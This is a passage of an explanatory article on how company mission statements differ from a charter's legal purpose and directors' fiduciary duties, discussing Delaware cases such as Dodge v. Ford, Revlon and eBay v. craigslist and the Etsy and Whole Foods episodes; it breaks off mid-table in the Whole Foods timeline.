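# Company mission statements and legal purpose: what happens when they conflict

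## How does a mission statement differ from a company's legal purpose?

A mission statement is a company's public account of what it is for. Managers write it, usually in a sentence or two, and it usually has no legal force of its own. A company's legal purpose is what the law requires or allows the people who run it to pursue. It comes from the charter, which the founders file with a state to create the company, and from the duties that directors owe to the company and its shareholders. No general rule requires the mission to match the legal purpose, and most American companies leave the mission out of the charter. Delaware law matters most here because most large US companies incorporate there.

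### The company and the people who run it

A corporation is a legal person, separate from the people who own it or work for it. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, it begins to exist when its founders file the charter with the Secretary of State, and it lasts indefinitely unless the charter sets an end date. It can own property, make contracts and sue in its own name. Its shareholders do not normally have to pay its debts. Elizabeth Pollman's *The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause* (2021) traces this separate personality to the churches and universities of medieval Europe. When a bishop who managed church land died, the church still owned the land, so it did not pass to the bishop's heirs.

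A company's shareholders put in money and elect directors. The directors, acting together as the board, manage the business or oversee those who do. Officers, such as the chief executive, run the company from day to day, and in practice the board hires and fires them. Under the Delaware Code, holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove any director without giving a reason, except at companies whose directors serve staggered terms. So a chief executive who announces a mission answers to the board, and the board answers to the shareholders. The employees, customers and neighborhoods that missions tend to mention have no vote unless they own shares or the charter gives them some special right.

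### Who writes the rules, and who can change them

The charter is the nearest thing a company has to a constitution, a comparison also made in H2O's law-school casebook *Corporations*. Some states call it the articles of incorporation, and Delaware calls it the certificate of incorporation. The founders write it, and they or the first directors can change it by themselves until the company has received payment for its shares. After that, the board must generally pass a resolution proposing the amendment and declaring it advisable, and holders of a majority of all the voting shares must approve it, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. The Delaware Code expressly allows an amendment to change the company's "purposes." Founders can require a higher threshold for amendments, such as two-thirds of the shares, and later shareholders can remove that requirement only by the same higher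 vote.

Every Delaware charter must contain a purpose clause, which describes what business the company may do. Founders can satisfy this requirement with the stock phrase "any lawful act or activity", which covers everything legal except what the charter expressly rules out. They can write a narrower clause, but few do.

The bylaws rank below the charter, and a bylaw that contradicts the charter has no force. They deal with more routine matters, such as the number of directors and the duties of each officer. The founders or first directors adopt them. Once the company has sold shares, the shareholders can change the bylaws. The charter may also give the board this power, but the shareholders keep theirs.

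Judges, rather than the company, developed the fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and loyalty for someone else's benefit. They did so case by case. Lori Will, a judge on the Delaware court that hears most company disputes, summarized the duties in a speech later published as *Back to Basics* (Will, 2026): "Be faithful. Be informed." The duty of care is about how directors make decisions. They must look at the important information, question what managers tell them and take advice where they need it. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language guide to its company law, gives the standard as gross negligence, so a court steps in only when directors fall drastically short of what a careful person would do. A company's charter can also excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness.

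A mission statement can't excuse directors from the duty of loyalty. That duty requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders and not to use their position to enrich themselves. They must also keep the company within its charter and the law, even when breaking the law would be profitable. Under the business judgment rule, judges will not second-guess directors' decisions if the directors are informed, honest and free of conflicts.

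There is less agreement about what loyal directors should aim at. Will holds that they owe their loyalty to the shareholders, and that the interests of employees or the environment "can be a means, but not an end". This is a version of shareholder primacy, the doctrine that directors must run the company for its shareholders' financial benefit. Will's speech is good evidence of how one experienced judge on the court thinks, but it is not a ruling, and some scholars read the same cases more loosely.

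### Starbucks' mission and Starbucks' articles

An ordinary company's mission statement can differ greatly from its legal purpose, as Starbucks' does. In January 2025 its chief executive, Brian Niccol, sent employees a new mission statement in a message, Starbucks' *Evolving our mission*: to be the leading seller of the world's finest coffee, "inspiring and nurturing the human spirit". In the articles of incorporation that Starbucks (2015) restated ten years earlier, the "Purposes" section covers "any and all business for which corporations may be incorporated" under the law of Washington, its home state, including but not limited to running coffee and espresso bars.

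Coffee appears in both, but in the articles it is only an example. Starbucks could close every café and sell tractors and still be acting within its legal purposes. The articles' purpose clause does not mention the quality of the coffee or the human spirit. The mission is also much easier to change. A chief executive can announce new wording in a staff message, as Niccol did. He quoted the company's first mission statement, from 1990, which was only about being the premier purveyor of fine coffee, and presented the new wording as a return to that heritage. If Starbucks were a Delaware company, changing the purpose clause would take a board resolution and a shareholder vote.

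The law professors Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon found in *Should Corporations Have a Purpose?* (2021) that the typical charter names neither profit nor any social mission as the company's goal. Salesforce, a software company that advertises its commitment to society, has the stock purpose clause. Even a long clause may leave out what the owners care about most. Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops owned by five members of one family, has a purpose clause of seventeen paragraphs that never mentions religion, as Pollman points out. The family's commitment to run the business on biblical principles is in a separate, non-binding statement. Few people doubt that the family means it, so a mission's absence from the charter is poor evidence that the owners are insincere. Its absence mostly shows that the next owners would be free to drop the mission.

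Some European companies go a little further. The articles of Nestlé, the Swiss food company, commit it to "aim for long-term, sustainable value creation", and Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, strives under its articles to act in a financially, environmentally and socially responsible way. Fisch and Solomon consider even these too vague to be real commitments. That seems right, since a board could probably defend almost any decision as an attempt to create long-term value.

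### How purpose clauses lost their content

For most of their history, charters stated a mission. A king, a pope or a parliament granted each one separately, for a particular activity, and often explained why the activity deserved the privilege. A charter granted to the monks of Rebais in 625 described their work of prayer for the church, the king and the fatherland. American state legislatures continued the practice after independence. Most of the business corporations they chartered before 1800 built canals, turnpikes and bridges or provided other local services, frequently with a monopoly or the power to take land. In return, the public expected the company to build the project or provide the service. A state could revoke the charter of a company that neglected its task, though Pollman calls this an imperfect remedy and a last resort.

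A company had no power to act outside its stated purpose. Lawyers call such an act *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers", and courts could treat it as void. In *Pearce v. Madison & Indianapolis R. R. Co.*, from its December 1858 term, the Supreme Court applied this rule to two Indiana companies chartered to build railroads. The companies had merged their management and bought a steamboat with promissory notes, to run on the Ohio River in connection with their trains. Samuel Pearce, who had acquired the notes, sued for the money, and the court held that he could not collect. The charters did not authorize the companies to run a steamboat, and anyone who dealt with the managers had to take notice of the limits on their authority.

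The justices relied partly on an English case that deals even more directly with the conflict between purpose and profit. A railway company wanted to support a steamship service from the port of Harwich, at the end of its line, to northern Europe. Its directors argued that the ships would bring the railway more traffic and its shareholders more profit. The judge, Lord Langdale, stopped them at a shareholder's request. A company with a specific charter therefore could not go outside its stated purpose, even to earn more profit.

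Corruption and pressure from business ended this system. Because charters were valuable, politicians could grant them to allies and refuse them to competitors. States responded with general incorporation laws, which let anyone who filed the right papers form a company on standard terms. Companies also wanted to move into new lines of work, and some were powerful enough to get around their charters. The Pennsylvania Railroad's charter covered rail transport within one state, so the company persuaded the legislature to charter a holding company with general purposes and used it to buy railways elsewhere. Connecticut's 1837 statute already allowed companies for manufacturing, mining "or any other lawful business", and by 1875 such wording was common.

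Investors had also changed. Many early shareholders were local merchants and farmers who meant to use the canal or bridge themselves, so a narrow purpose clause protected them as consumers. A shareholder who only wants a profit has much less reason to care what the company makes. Pollman draws on work by the legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Mariana Pargendler for this point, and also describes how the courts changed. Judges had once asked whether directors were pursuing the purpose in the charter. As that purpose became generic, they came to ask whether directors were serving the company and its shareholders. Much of the modern gap between mission and duty goes back to this change, because shareholders' interests replaced the particular goal to which the charter had once bound directors.

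The *ultra vires* rule survives in a weak form. Under the Delaware provision in FindLaw's *Effect of lack of corporate capacity or power; ultra vires*, an act is no longer invalid merely because the company lacked the power to do it. A shareholder can still ask a court to stop the act, the company can sue the directors or officers responsible, and the Attorney General can seek to halt the unauthorized business or dissolve the company. These remedies have very little use when a company's purpose clause permits anything lawful, but they would matter more if its charter set a real limit.

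Companies still needed a way to tell people what they stood for, and they found it outside the charter. National brands came in the mid-nineteenth century, when railways brought goods to customers who would never meet the maker. Corporate philanthropy followed. Mission statements came later, after the word "mission" had passed from the Jesuits to the military and then, in the middle of the twentieth century, to business. They were widespread by the 1980s, and researchers who have since studied those of US public companies found many of them full of platitudes and short on measurable goals. In 1973 the management writer Peter Drucker argued that "a business is not defined by its name, statutes, or articles of incorporation" but by its mission. That may well be sound advice to managers, but it is wrong as a description of the law, since directors must obey the articles and can ignore the mission.

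Scholars disagree about how much the purpose clause still matters. Fisch and Solomon regard the generic version as effectively meaningless. Pollman argues that the word "lawful" still has some effect, because courts have based on it a duty of good faith that forbids directors to break the law for profit and requires them to set up some system for monitoring compliance. Both views can be largely true, because the clause gives directors no goal to pursue but helps limit how they may act.

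### When a company departs from its mission

People who complain that a company has betrayed its mission may be describing any of three different situations. A useful test is what a loyal and careful director would have done.

Usually, a company's charter doesn't mention its mission, and a loyal director may keep the mission or drop it. Starbucks' directors breach no duty by approving a new slogan, and they would breach none by keeping the old one at a reasonable cost to the business. A broad purpose clause gives a company more room to pursue a mission than a narrow one did. Courts once treated gifts to charity as beyond a company's powers, as H2O notes, but companies now make them freely. However, a broad clause only permits a company to pursue its mission, so the mission lasts only as long as the people in charge want it to.

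In other cases a legal duty conflicts with the mission, and a loyal director may have to set the mission aside. This is most likely when a company is for sale or its owners are fighting over control. The founders of craigslist, the classified-ads website, ran it largely as a free community service while eBay held a minority of the shares. They adopted a "poison pill", a device that deters a shareholder from buying more stock, and defended it as protection for the site's culture. A Delaware court struck it down, ruling that this mission did not justify using the pill against a fellow shareholder. It said a for-profit corporation is "not an appropriate vehicle for purely philanthropic ends" when other shareholders want a return. Fisch and Solomon stress that the ruling was limited. The judge did not order the founders to start charging for ads, and accepted that they could preserve the site's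 culture as long as they held a majority.

Directors can also breach a legal duty that supports the company's mission. In such cases, a loyal and careful director would have kept to the mission. Blue Bell, an American company, makes only ice cream, so keeping it safe to eat served the company's commercial interest, protected its customers and was required by law. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a shareholder alleged that the board had no system of its own for overseeing food safety, despite warning signs. Delaware's Supreme Court refused to dismiss the claim. It did not find the directors liable at that stage, but it accepted that such a failure, if proved, would be a breach of duty and more than a bad business decision.

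Charities are in this last situation far more often than companies, because their purposes bind them. Nonprofit Law Blog's *The Mission Statement* gives the example of a charity whose articles limit it to relieving poverty in Orange County, California. The charity may do only an insubstantial amount of other work, however worthy, and its directors must judge its best interests in light of that purpose. Under charitable trust law, what the charity has told the public on its website and in its fundraising appeals may also help define its purpose, so statements that would only be publicity for Starbucks can become part of a charity's legal obligations.

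## Must directors put shareholders' returns first?

Under Delaware law, the directors of an ordinary company should try to increase its long-term value for shareholders. They rarely lose a lawsuit for doing otherwise, because courts defer to them on ordinary business decisions. A board can pay generous wages, give to charity or turn away profitable customers as long as it can connect the decision to the company's future. It has much less freedom when its members have a personal stake in the outcome, are fighting a shareholder over control, or are selling the company.

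### Henry Ford's dividend

The best-known statement of shareholder primacy comes from a Michigan lawsuit against the Ford Motor Company. In the summer of 1916 the company had just finished its most prosperous year and held nearly $54 million in cash and bonds. Henry Ford, who dominated the board, decided to keep paying the regular dividend of $1.2 million a year but to stop the larger special dividends indefinitely. He planned to roughly double the factory, build an iron smelter and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, giving up at least $48 million in a year's sales revenue. He said his ambition was "to employ still more men" and to help them build up their lives and homes. John and Horace Dodge, minority shareholders who had started their own car company, sued to get a dividend and stop the expansion.

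In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), the Dodge brothers won their dividend but lost their other claims. Justice Ostrander wrote for Michigan's Supreme Court that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". Directors may choose how to pursue that profit, but they may not substitute another purpose. They could build a hospital for employees as an incidental expense, but they could not run the company on a general plan to benefit mankind at the shareholders' expense. The court upheld the trial judge's order to pay out about $19.3 million, partly because the company could have paid for all its planned projects at once, at a cost of roughly $24 million, and still had nearly $30 million on hand.

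However, the court reversed the trial judge's orders against the expansion and the smelter. "The judges are not business experts," Ostrander wrote, adding that companies must often plan for a long future. The court left wages, working hours and car prices to the directors, so Ford kept his price cut. The company appears to have paid the dividend in July 1919, since Simons (1927), in the later tax case *Kales v. Woodworth*, describes a payment to another shareholder then. Shareholders receive dividends in proportion to their holdings, so Ford himself received most of the money.

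Scholars dispute how much the famous sentence about profit matters. Rhee (2023) calls it gratuitous. The court also quoted at length an older, narrower rule that directors may not arbitrarily hoard a surplus, and the dividend does seem to rest on that rule. The law professor Mark Roe argues that Ford had good commercial reasons for his policy. He had a highly profitable monopoly to maintain, he needed cash for the huge River Rouge factory, and he paid high wages partly to keep unions out. Saying so in court would have damaged the brand with both workers and car buyers, so if Roe is right, Ford lost partly because he withheld the explanation that would have helped him most.

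### What directors should do and what courts check

A director can fall short of the duty and still win in court. Laster (2013), a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, explains this in *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* by separating two standards. The standard of conduct is that directors ought to try, in good faith and with good information, to maximize the company's value for its residual claimants, the people who get whatever is left after the company has met its contracts. In a solvent company these are the common shareholders. The standard of review is the test a court applies when somebody sues, which Laster notes is always more forgiving of directors than the standard of conduct.

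The most lenient test is the business judgment rule. The court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. A shareholder who challenges a decision must produce evidence against that presumption, for example that most of the directors who approved it had a personal interest, lacked important information or acted in bad faith. Without such evidence, the decision stands if the court can attribute it to any rational business purpose, even if the directors cannot show that it was the best option.

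Suppose a retailer's mission promises to treat workers well, and its board raises wages far above those of its competitors. A shareholder complains that the money should have gone into dividends, and the directors answer that well-paid staff stay longer and serve customers better. A court will not test that prediction. It also will not object merely because profits fall for several years, since the directors choose the period over which they pursue the company's goals. In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster*, Chandler (2010) includes charitable gifts, higher pay and the promotion of a particular corporate culture among the decisions protected in this way. Each must lead "at some point" to value for shareholders, but judges accept any rational explanation of how it might.

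Such accounts are hard to disprove. Drawing on work by the law professor Dorothy Lund, Fisch and Solomon argue in *Should Corporations Have a Purpose?* that the effect of a socially minded decision on profits may depend on the company's reputation, on what competitors do and on whether it heads off stricter regulation. In 2018, after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Dick's Sporting Goods stopped selling guns in some of its stores. Its chief executive, Edward Stack, believed the company would lose $250 million, and said, "I don't really care what the financial implication is." Sales at those stores later grew. No shareholder sued, and Fisch and Solomon doubt that a suit would have succeeded. They are probably right, although Stack's remark was as legally unhelpful as anything Henry Ford said, and a careful lawyer would have advised him to justify the decision as good for the brand.

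### Where the protection ended for craigslist

Directors lose the protection of the business judgment rule when most of them have a conflict of interest, and courts review their decisions more closely when they put up defenses against a takeover. The craigslist dispute involved both situations. In 2004 eBay paid $32 million for a 28.4% stake in craigslist. Half went to a departing shareholder, and $8 million each went to Craig Newmark, the founder, and James Buckmaster, the chief executive, who owned all the other shares. eBay kept the right to compete, and in June 2007 it launched a rival American site called Kijiji. Newmark and Buckmaster, acting as directors, responded in January 2008 with three measures, and Chandler applied a different test to each.

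| Measure | Effect on eBay | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison pill | Deterred it from buying more shares or selling its stake as one block | Enhanced scrutiny: directors must prove a proper purpose and a reasonable response | Struck down |
| Staggered board, with one seat up for election each year | Ended its power to elect one of the three directors by itself | Business judgment rule: any rational business purpose is enough | Upheld |
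| New shares for holders who gave craigslist first refusal on their stock | Cut its stake to 24.9% when it declined | Entire fairness: directors must prove fair dealing and a fair price | Struck down |

Newmark and Buckmaster said that the pill would protect craigslist's mission after their deaths, when eBay might buy control from their heirs and start charging for much more of the site. Delaware's courts had once accepted a board's wish to protect a corporate culture, in a case about the journalistic independence of Time Inc., but Chandler considered craigslist's free classified ads a sales tactic. He found that the two men had made no serious attempt to prove that refusing to earn more from the site made the company more valuable, and that they had really adopted the pill to punish eBay for competing. He also ruled that directors of a for-profit company must, at a minimum, act to promote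 its value for the shareholders.

Newmark and Buckmaster had evidence for a better argument, that craigslist's commercial success depended on its community mission. Buckmaster testified to this, and Chandler accepted that free ads attracted the users whom employers and New York apartment brokers paid to reach. That would probably have been enough under the business judgment rule, which requires only a rational link to profit, but under enhanced scrutiny the directors had to prove the link. Even if they had proved it, the poison pill would have failed, because they already had enough votes to preserve the culture for as long as they lived and kept their shares.

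The court upheld the staggered board because it served an ordinary business purpose, keeping a competitor's director out of confidential board meetings. eBay had also agreed to give up its right to block such changes if it chose to compete. The share issue was a deal between the company and the two men who approved it for the company, so it had to pass the strictest test. All three shareholders could get one new share for every five on which they gave craigslist first refusal. But Newmark's and Buckmaster's shares already carried a similar restriction and eBay's had none, so eBay would have given up more for the same reward.

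Chandler canceled the poison pill and the share issue but did not order anyone to pay eBay's legal fees. He observed that there would have been no one to object if Newmark and Buckmaster had been the only shareholders affected by their decisions. A mission that costs money is therefore much safer when all of a company's shareholders accept it, and Newmark and Buckmaster gave up that protection by taking $16 million from eBay.

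### When the company is for sale

Directors have the least room to pursue a mission when they are selling the company for cash. In 1985 Pantry Pride offered $45 a share for the cosmetics company Revlon, according to Quimbee's *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc*, a case summary for law students. Revlon's board thought the price too low, and its defenses included an offer to exchange up to 10 million of the company's shares for notes, a form of debt. As the bidding went on, the board favored a different buyer, the investment firm Forstmann Little. It gave Forstmann a "lock-up", an agreement that makes it harder for a rival bidder to win, and promised not to shop for other offers. The directors justified the deal partly as protection for the noteholders.

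In *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc* (Moore, 1986), Delaware's Supreme Court upheld an injunction against Revlon's agreements with Forstmann. The court found that the directors' early defenses were reasonable responses to a low bid. But once the breakup of the company was inevitable, their role changed from "defenders of the corporate bastion to auctioneers", and they had to get the best price for the shareholders. The directors breached their duty of loyalty by favoring the noteholders, who already had their contract rights, at the shareholders' expense. Moore wrote that a board may consider employees, creditors or communities in other takeover fights if there is some rationally related benefit to shareholders, but not during an auction. A board choosing between two cash bids therefore can't accept the lower one in return for the buyer's promise to keep the company's mission.

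Faegre Drinker's *Revlon Duties* (2022), a law firm's guide for directors, describes the duty as taking reasonable steps to get the best price available. It applies to sales and other changes of control, and the courts have had to decide which deals count. The law professor Stephen Bainbridge, in *The Geography of Revlon-Land*, complains that the auctioneer metaphor hid serious problems of doctrine. Time's directors could pursue a merger with Warner instead of accepting Paramount's offer, partly because nobody would control the combined company and its shareholders would keep a stake in its future. In a later case about Paramount's own planned merger, the judges found a probable breach because the merged company would have had a controlling shareholder, who could change the directors' long-term plan at will.

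Shareholders may also want opposite things from a sale. Trados, a translation-software company, had raised money from venture capital funds, whose preferred stock entitled them to $57.9 million before the common shareholders received anything. By 2004 the funds' representatives on the board wanted to get the funds' money out. The board adopted an incentive plan that paid managers for achieving a sale even if common shareholders got nothing. The business then reached record revenue under a new chief executive, but the funds' directors had no interest in paying for his growth plan. In July 2005 SDL, a competitor, bought the company for $60 million.

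| Recipient | Amount invested | Share of the $60 million |
|---|---|---|
| Managers and other employees, under the incentive plan | – | $7.8 million |
| All preferred shareholders, including the five below | – | $52.2 million |
| Hg | $16.6 million | $18.9 million |
| Wachovia | $6.0 million | $8.1 million |
| Sequoia | $3.8 million | $4.4 million |
| Invision | $4.0 million | $4.3 million |
| Mentor | $0.19 million | $0.22 million |
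| Common shareholders | – | Nothing |

Without the incentive plan, the common shareholders would have received $2.1 million. The preferred shareholders later lost about $3 million of their share to claims under the sale agreement, but the common shareholders still received nothing. Marc Christen, who owned about 5% of the common stock, sued. Because most of the directors had a conflict of interest, the directors had to prove that the sale was entirely fair.

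They succeeded, though Laster was scathing about their conduct. They had followed no fair process, and their testimony was full of contradictions. But he found that the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale, because the company's business plan would never have earned enough to pay off the preferred stock with anything left over. Paying nothing for the common stock was therefore fair, and Christen recovered nothing. The legal principle still favored him, since directors generally owe their duty to the common shareholders, and investors with special contract rights can't demand that the board maximize the value of those rights. Founders and employees usually hold common stock, so shareholder primacy can protect them against the investors who control the board.

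### Whose returns count

Most large investors own shares in hundreds of companies, and a company that profits by harming the wider economy may cost them more elsewhere than it earns them. James McRitchie, a shareholder in Meta, argued that its directors therefore had a legal duty to manage it for the good of its shareholders' whole portfolios, and so of the economy as a whole. Institutions, most of them widely diversified, held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares. McRitchie alleged that the company had pursued user engagement at the expense of safety. Its own research had found that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. In 2021 it spent $44 billion buying back its own shares, compared with the $5 billion its board said it spent on safety.

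Meta's directors replied that they did manage the company for its own value and that Delaware law required it. In *James McRitchie v. Mark Zuckerberg, et al*, Laster (2024) agreed and dismissed the case before trial, even though he had to assume at that stage that the alleged facts were true. He held that directors owe duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company, a point so basic that no Delaware court had felt the need to state it. He doubted that McRitchie's theory would work well, and as a trial judge he was not free to adopt it anyway. Founders who like the theory can write it into their company's charter.

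A board therefore has to justify an expensive mission by pointing to some benefit to its own company, not to gains elsewhere in its shareholders' portfolios. But the ruling did not oblige Meta to put engagement ahead of teenagers' health. If its directors had spent far more on safety to protect Meta's reputation or avoid regulation, the business judgment rule would have protected that decision too.

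### Is the standard charter neutral?

In *There's no neutral position*, the entrepreneur Eric Ries argues that a charter permitting any lawful business only appears to leave the company's goal open, because people now widely interpret this standard clause as an obligation to maximize shareholders' returns. He says Delaware's courts made profit the "sole responsibility" of a corporation during the 1980s, with Revlon as the leading case. He was responding to a 2026 ruling that Revlon does not govern directors of public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public benefit.

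Ries is right that a standard charter has consequences. The Trados and Meta judgments confirm that directors of an ordinary Delaware company start with a duty to increase its value for shareholders, and founders accept that duty if their charter says nothing about it. But the duty was created by judges, not by the words "any lawful", and it applies to broad and narrow purpose clauses alike unless the charter changes it. In 1919, the Michigan court imposed it on a company organized specifically to make motors, cars and their parts. Ries also reads Revlon too broadly. The line he quotes about auctioneers describes a board that is already selling its company, which most boards are usually not doing.

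Lynn Stout, a law professor at Cornell, argued in *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012) that directors have no general duty to maximize returns and are legally free to pursue other goals. She argued that Revlon covers only an unusual situation, and she read the Ford case as being about a controlling shareholder's duty not to oppress the minority. Fisch and Solomon suggest a similar reading of the craigslist case. They also cite the US Supreme Court's 2014 decision in favor of Hobby Lobby, in which the Court observed that modern law does not make companies pursue profit "at the expense of everything else". However, that case was about religious freedom, and all the shareholders belonged to one family. Ries recommends Stout's book, even though she denies the duty that he finds in every standard charter.

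Leo Strine, who led the Court of Chancery and later Delaware's Supreme Court, took the opposite view. In a 2012 article that Laster quotes in the Trados judgment, Strine accepted that companies may give to charity or raise wages, but only as a means to greater long-term profit. The shareholders' interest "must always, within legal limits, be the end". He argued in *The Dangers of Denial* (2015) that telling people anything else misleads them. Only shareholders elect the directors and can sue to enforce their duties. Workers and communities who believe that directors are free to put them first may rely on goodwill when they should be pressing for stronger laws.

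Strine has the better case on what Delaware expects of directors, since judges have repeatedly described the duty as he does. Stout was closer to the truth about what courts enforce, since none of the five judgments made a company raise its prices, cut its wages or change its products to earn more. Ford had to pay out surplus cash, the Revlon board lost over how it handled a sale, and the craigslist board lost over how it handled a fight with a shareholder. The duty still influences directors who never end up in court, because a conscientious board asks its lawyers what the law expects and usually tries to do it.

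### Laws that name other groups

Most American states, though not Delaware, have "constituency statutes", which expressly let directors consider people other than shareholders. Wisconsin's covers employees, suppliers, customers, communities and any other factors that a director "considers pertinent". Under such a law, a board has a much better argument for weighing jobs or a mission when it chooses a buyer. But the statutes don't require directors to consider other groups or give guidance on what to do when interests conflict, and shareholders still elect the board. Fisch and Solomon conclude that the statutes have had no tangible effect on how companies operate. They also knew of no Delaware case that had tested the similar permissions a few Delaware companies have put in their charters.

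British law makes the same kind of consideration compulsory. Under section 172 of the Companies Act 2006, directors must act in the way they believe, in good faith, is most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members (its shareholders) as a whole. In doing so, they must consider the long-term consequences, the interests of employees, relationships with suppliers and customers, the effects on the community and the environment, the company's reputation, and fairness between shareholders. The shareholders' benefit remains the goal, so the section is closer to Strine's account of Delaware law than its list of other interests might suggest. Directors owe the duty to the company, so an employee or a neighbor can't sue to enforce it. But if a company's purposes include something other than its members' benefit, its directors must, to that extent, act to achieve those purposes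 instead.

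## How do companies lose their missions without a lawsuit?

Most companies that abandon a mission never go to court over it. The people who hold the votes or supply the money want something else, and they replace the directors, sell the company or persuade its managers to change course. In 2017 investors pressed for the sale of Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, and of Whole Foods Market, a natural-foods grocer. In 2021 the board of Vectura, a British maker of inhalers, recommended selling it to a tobacco company. The law left all three boards more choice than their public statements suggested.

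### How investors apply pressure

Shareholders' main power is electing directors. A shareholder who thinks a mission costs too much can nominate rival candidates and ask other shareholders to support them. Lawyers call this a proxy fight, because most shareholders authorize someone else, a proxy, to vote for them. If the rivals win a majority of the seats, they can appoint a chief executive who will drop the mission.

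Few disputes reach court. An activist investor, often a hedge fund, buys a few percent of the shares, announces the purchase and publishes its demands, such as lower costs, new directors or a sale. It owns too few shares to win a vote alone, but other shareholders may join it if they are unhappy with the share price. Directors who expect to lose tend to make concessions before the vote, and may remove the chief executive, as the board of the French food company Danone did in 2021.

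A takeover bid puts the choice to shareholders more directly, by offering them more than the market price. Even those who value the mission have good reason to accept. A small shareholder who refuses cannot save the mission if most others sell, and may end up with shares in a company the bidder controls.

Executives' pay can weaken their resistance to dropping a mission or selling the company. Those who own shares or options lose money when an expensive mission holds down the share price, and gain when a bidder pays extra. Their contracts may also pay them if they lose their jobs. Whole Foods Market's *Form 8-K* (2017), a filing with the US securities regulator, describes an agreement with its finance chief, Keith Manbeck, made the day before the company signed its merger with Amazon. If he lost his job without cause after a change of control, he would receive $2 million, up to $975,000 more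 in place of a bonus, and all the shares and options promised when he was hired. An executive with these terms has less to fear from a sale, but they are not evidence that anyone bought Manbeck's support, because his job offer in early May had already provided for such an agreement.

A company often needs capital before any of this happens. When it sells new shares to pay for growth, it gives votes to people who may not care about its mission, and venture capital funds must eventually sell their shares to repay their investors. In the Thought Economics interview *Incorruptible*, Eric Ries cites a Harvard Law School study of venture-backed companies with standard governance. Only about 20% of their founding chief executives still had the job three years after the company went public. Some presumably left by choice, so the figure doesn't show how many lost a fight over the mission. *I wrote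 the playbook that built Big Tech* (Ries, 2026) describes a scientist who assumed that he could protect his new company's values because he would be its chief executive, which would work only as long as the board kept him.

### Etsy gives up its certificate

Etsy became a certified B Corp in 2012. The certification is a private label from B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental performance. A benefit corporation, by contrast, is a legal form, which Delaware calls a public benefit corporation (PBC). Gunther (2017) explains in *B Corporations, at a crossroads* that shareholders must approve this form, which then requires the company to consider society and the environment in its decisions.

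Certified B Corps and public benefit corporations (PBCs) have confusingly similar names, but the consequences of breaking their commitments are different. A certified company can lose the label if it falls short, or give it up whenever it likes. B Lab decides what counts as falling short. When a campaign group attacked Etsy for routing profits through Ireland to reduce its taxes, B Lab found the arrangement reasonable, according to the Smith School of Business (2016). A PBC's commitment is part of its charter, so its directors have a legal duty to consider it and need a shareholder vote to remove it.

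B Lab gave certified companies four years to adopt the legal form once their state offered it, as The Race to the Bottom's *The Curious Case of Etsy* notes. Delaware began to offer it in August 2013, so Etsy had until 2017, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Etsy's IPO* (2015), a law firm's commentary. Etsy went public in April 2015 as an ordinary Delaware corporation. Posner (2015) pointed out that converting would take the votes of at least 90% of the shares, and that shareholders who objected would have appraisal rights, meaning they could demand cash for their shares at a value set by a court. Delaware later lowered the threshold, but Etsy would probably have found it easier to convert before 2015, when it had far fewer shareholders to persuade.

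In 2017 an investment firm, Black-and-White Capital, wanted Etsy to consider a sale. On May 2 the company reported sales and profits below expectations and announced that Josh Silverman, one of its directors, would replace Chad Dickerson as chief executive. The shares fell about 9% the next day, to $10.41. Later that month two more investors, TPG and Dragoneer, revealed stakes of 4.3% and 3.7% and also pressed for a sale or similar deal, according to Market Realist's *Etsy in 2017* (2018). Etsy stayed independent but cut 230 jobs that year, 22% of its workforce.

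In November Silverman announced that Etsy would give up its certificate. In his statement, reprinted in full in EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Gives Up B Corp Status to Maintain Corporate Structure*, he called conversion "a complicated, and untested process for existing public companies". He noted that Etsy had been saying publicly for a year that it would not convert by the deadline, and Gunther was writing about the likely loss of the certificate in April, before Dickerson left. These dates don't quite fit the idea that the activists caused the decision. The new chairman, Fred Wilson, came from Union Square Ventures, an Etsy investor that had once praised B Corp status. USV's *B Corporation* argued that the best long-term steward of a network would create value for everyone in it "instead of solely for its shareholders".

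Delaware law allowed Etsy's decision but did not require it. Directors of an ordinary company can keep a certification that helps its reputation, and Etsy's directors could have asked the shareholders to approve a conversion. B Lab set the deadline. The law mattered only because it made conversion slow and uncertain for a company with public shareholders.

A month before giving up the certificate, Etsy adopted a new mission, "Keep Commerce Human", with a set of social and environmental goals. Silverman promised to publish the results and to include the goals in employees' individual targets for 2018, including his own. Those targets could have influenced managers' daily decisions more than the certificate did. But Etsy's managers now chose the goals and reported on them to their own board, and no outside assessor could withdraw a certificate if they failed.

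### Whole Foods finds a buyer

Whole Foods was better known for its mission than almost any other large American retailer. It sold natural and organic food under its own quality standards, and its co-founder and chief executive, John Mackey, said that a business should serve its workers, customers and suppliers as well as its investors. He told Fortune (2015) that people who would wreck their company or its values just because they were under attack were "not very deep".

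On April 10, 2017, the hedge fund Jana Partners disclosed that it held 8.8% of the shares. It had candidates ready for the board, and the deadline for starting a proxy fight was still four months away, Fortune (2017) reported. The company's later filing to shareholders gives dates and prices for what followed, which Kowitt (2017), in *How the Amazon-Whole Foods Deal Went Down*, summarizes:

| Date in 2017 | Event |
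|---|---|
| April 21 | A consultant to Whole Foods contacts Amazon |
| April 26 | Jana meets the managers and demands changes to the board |
| May 9 | Jana rejects the terms that Whole Foods offers |
| May 18 | Another company in the industry suggests a merger at $35–40 a share |
| May 23 | Amazon offers $41 |
| May 30 | The board asks for $45 |
| June 1 | Amazon makes a final offer of $42, and the board decides to go ahead |
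| June 15 | The board approves the merger unanimously |

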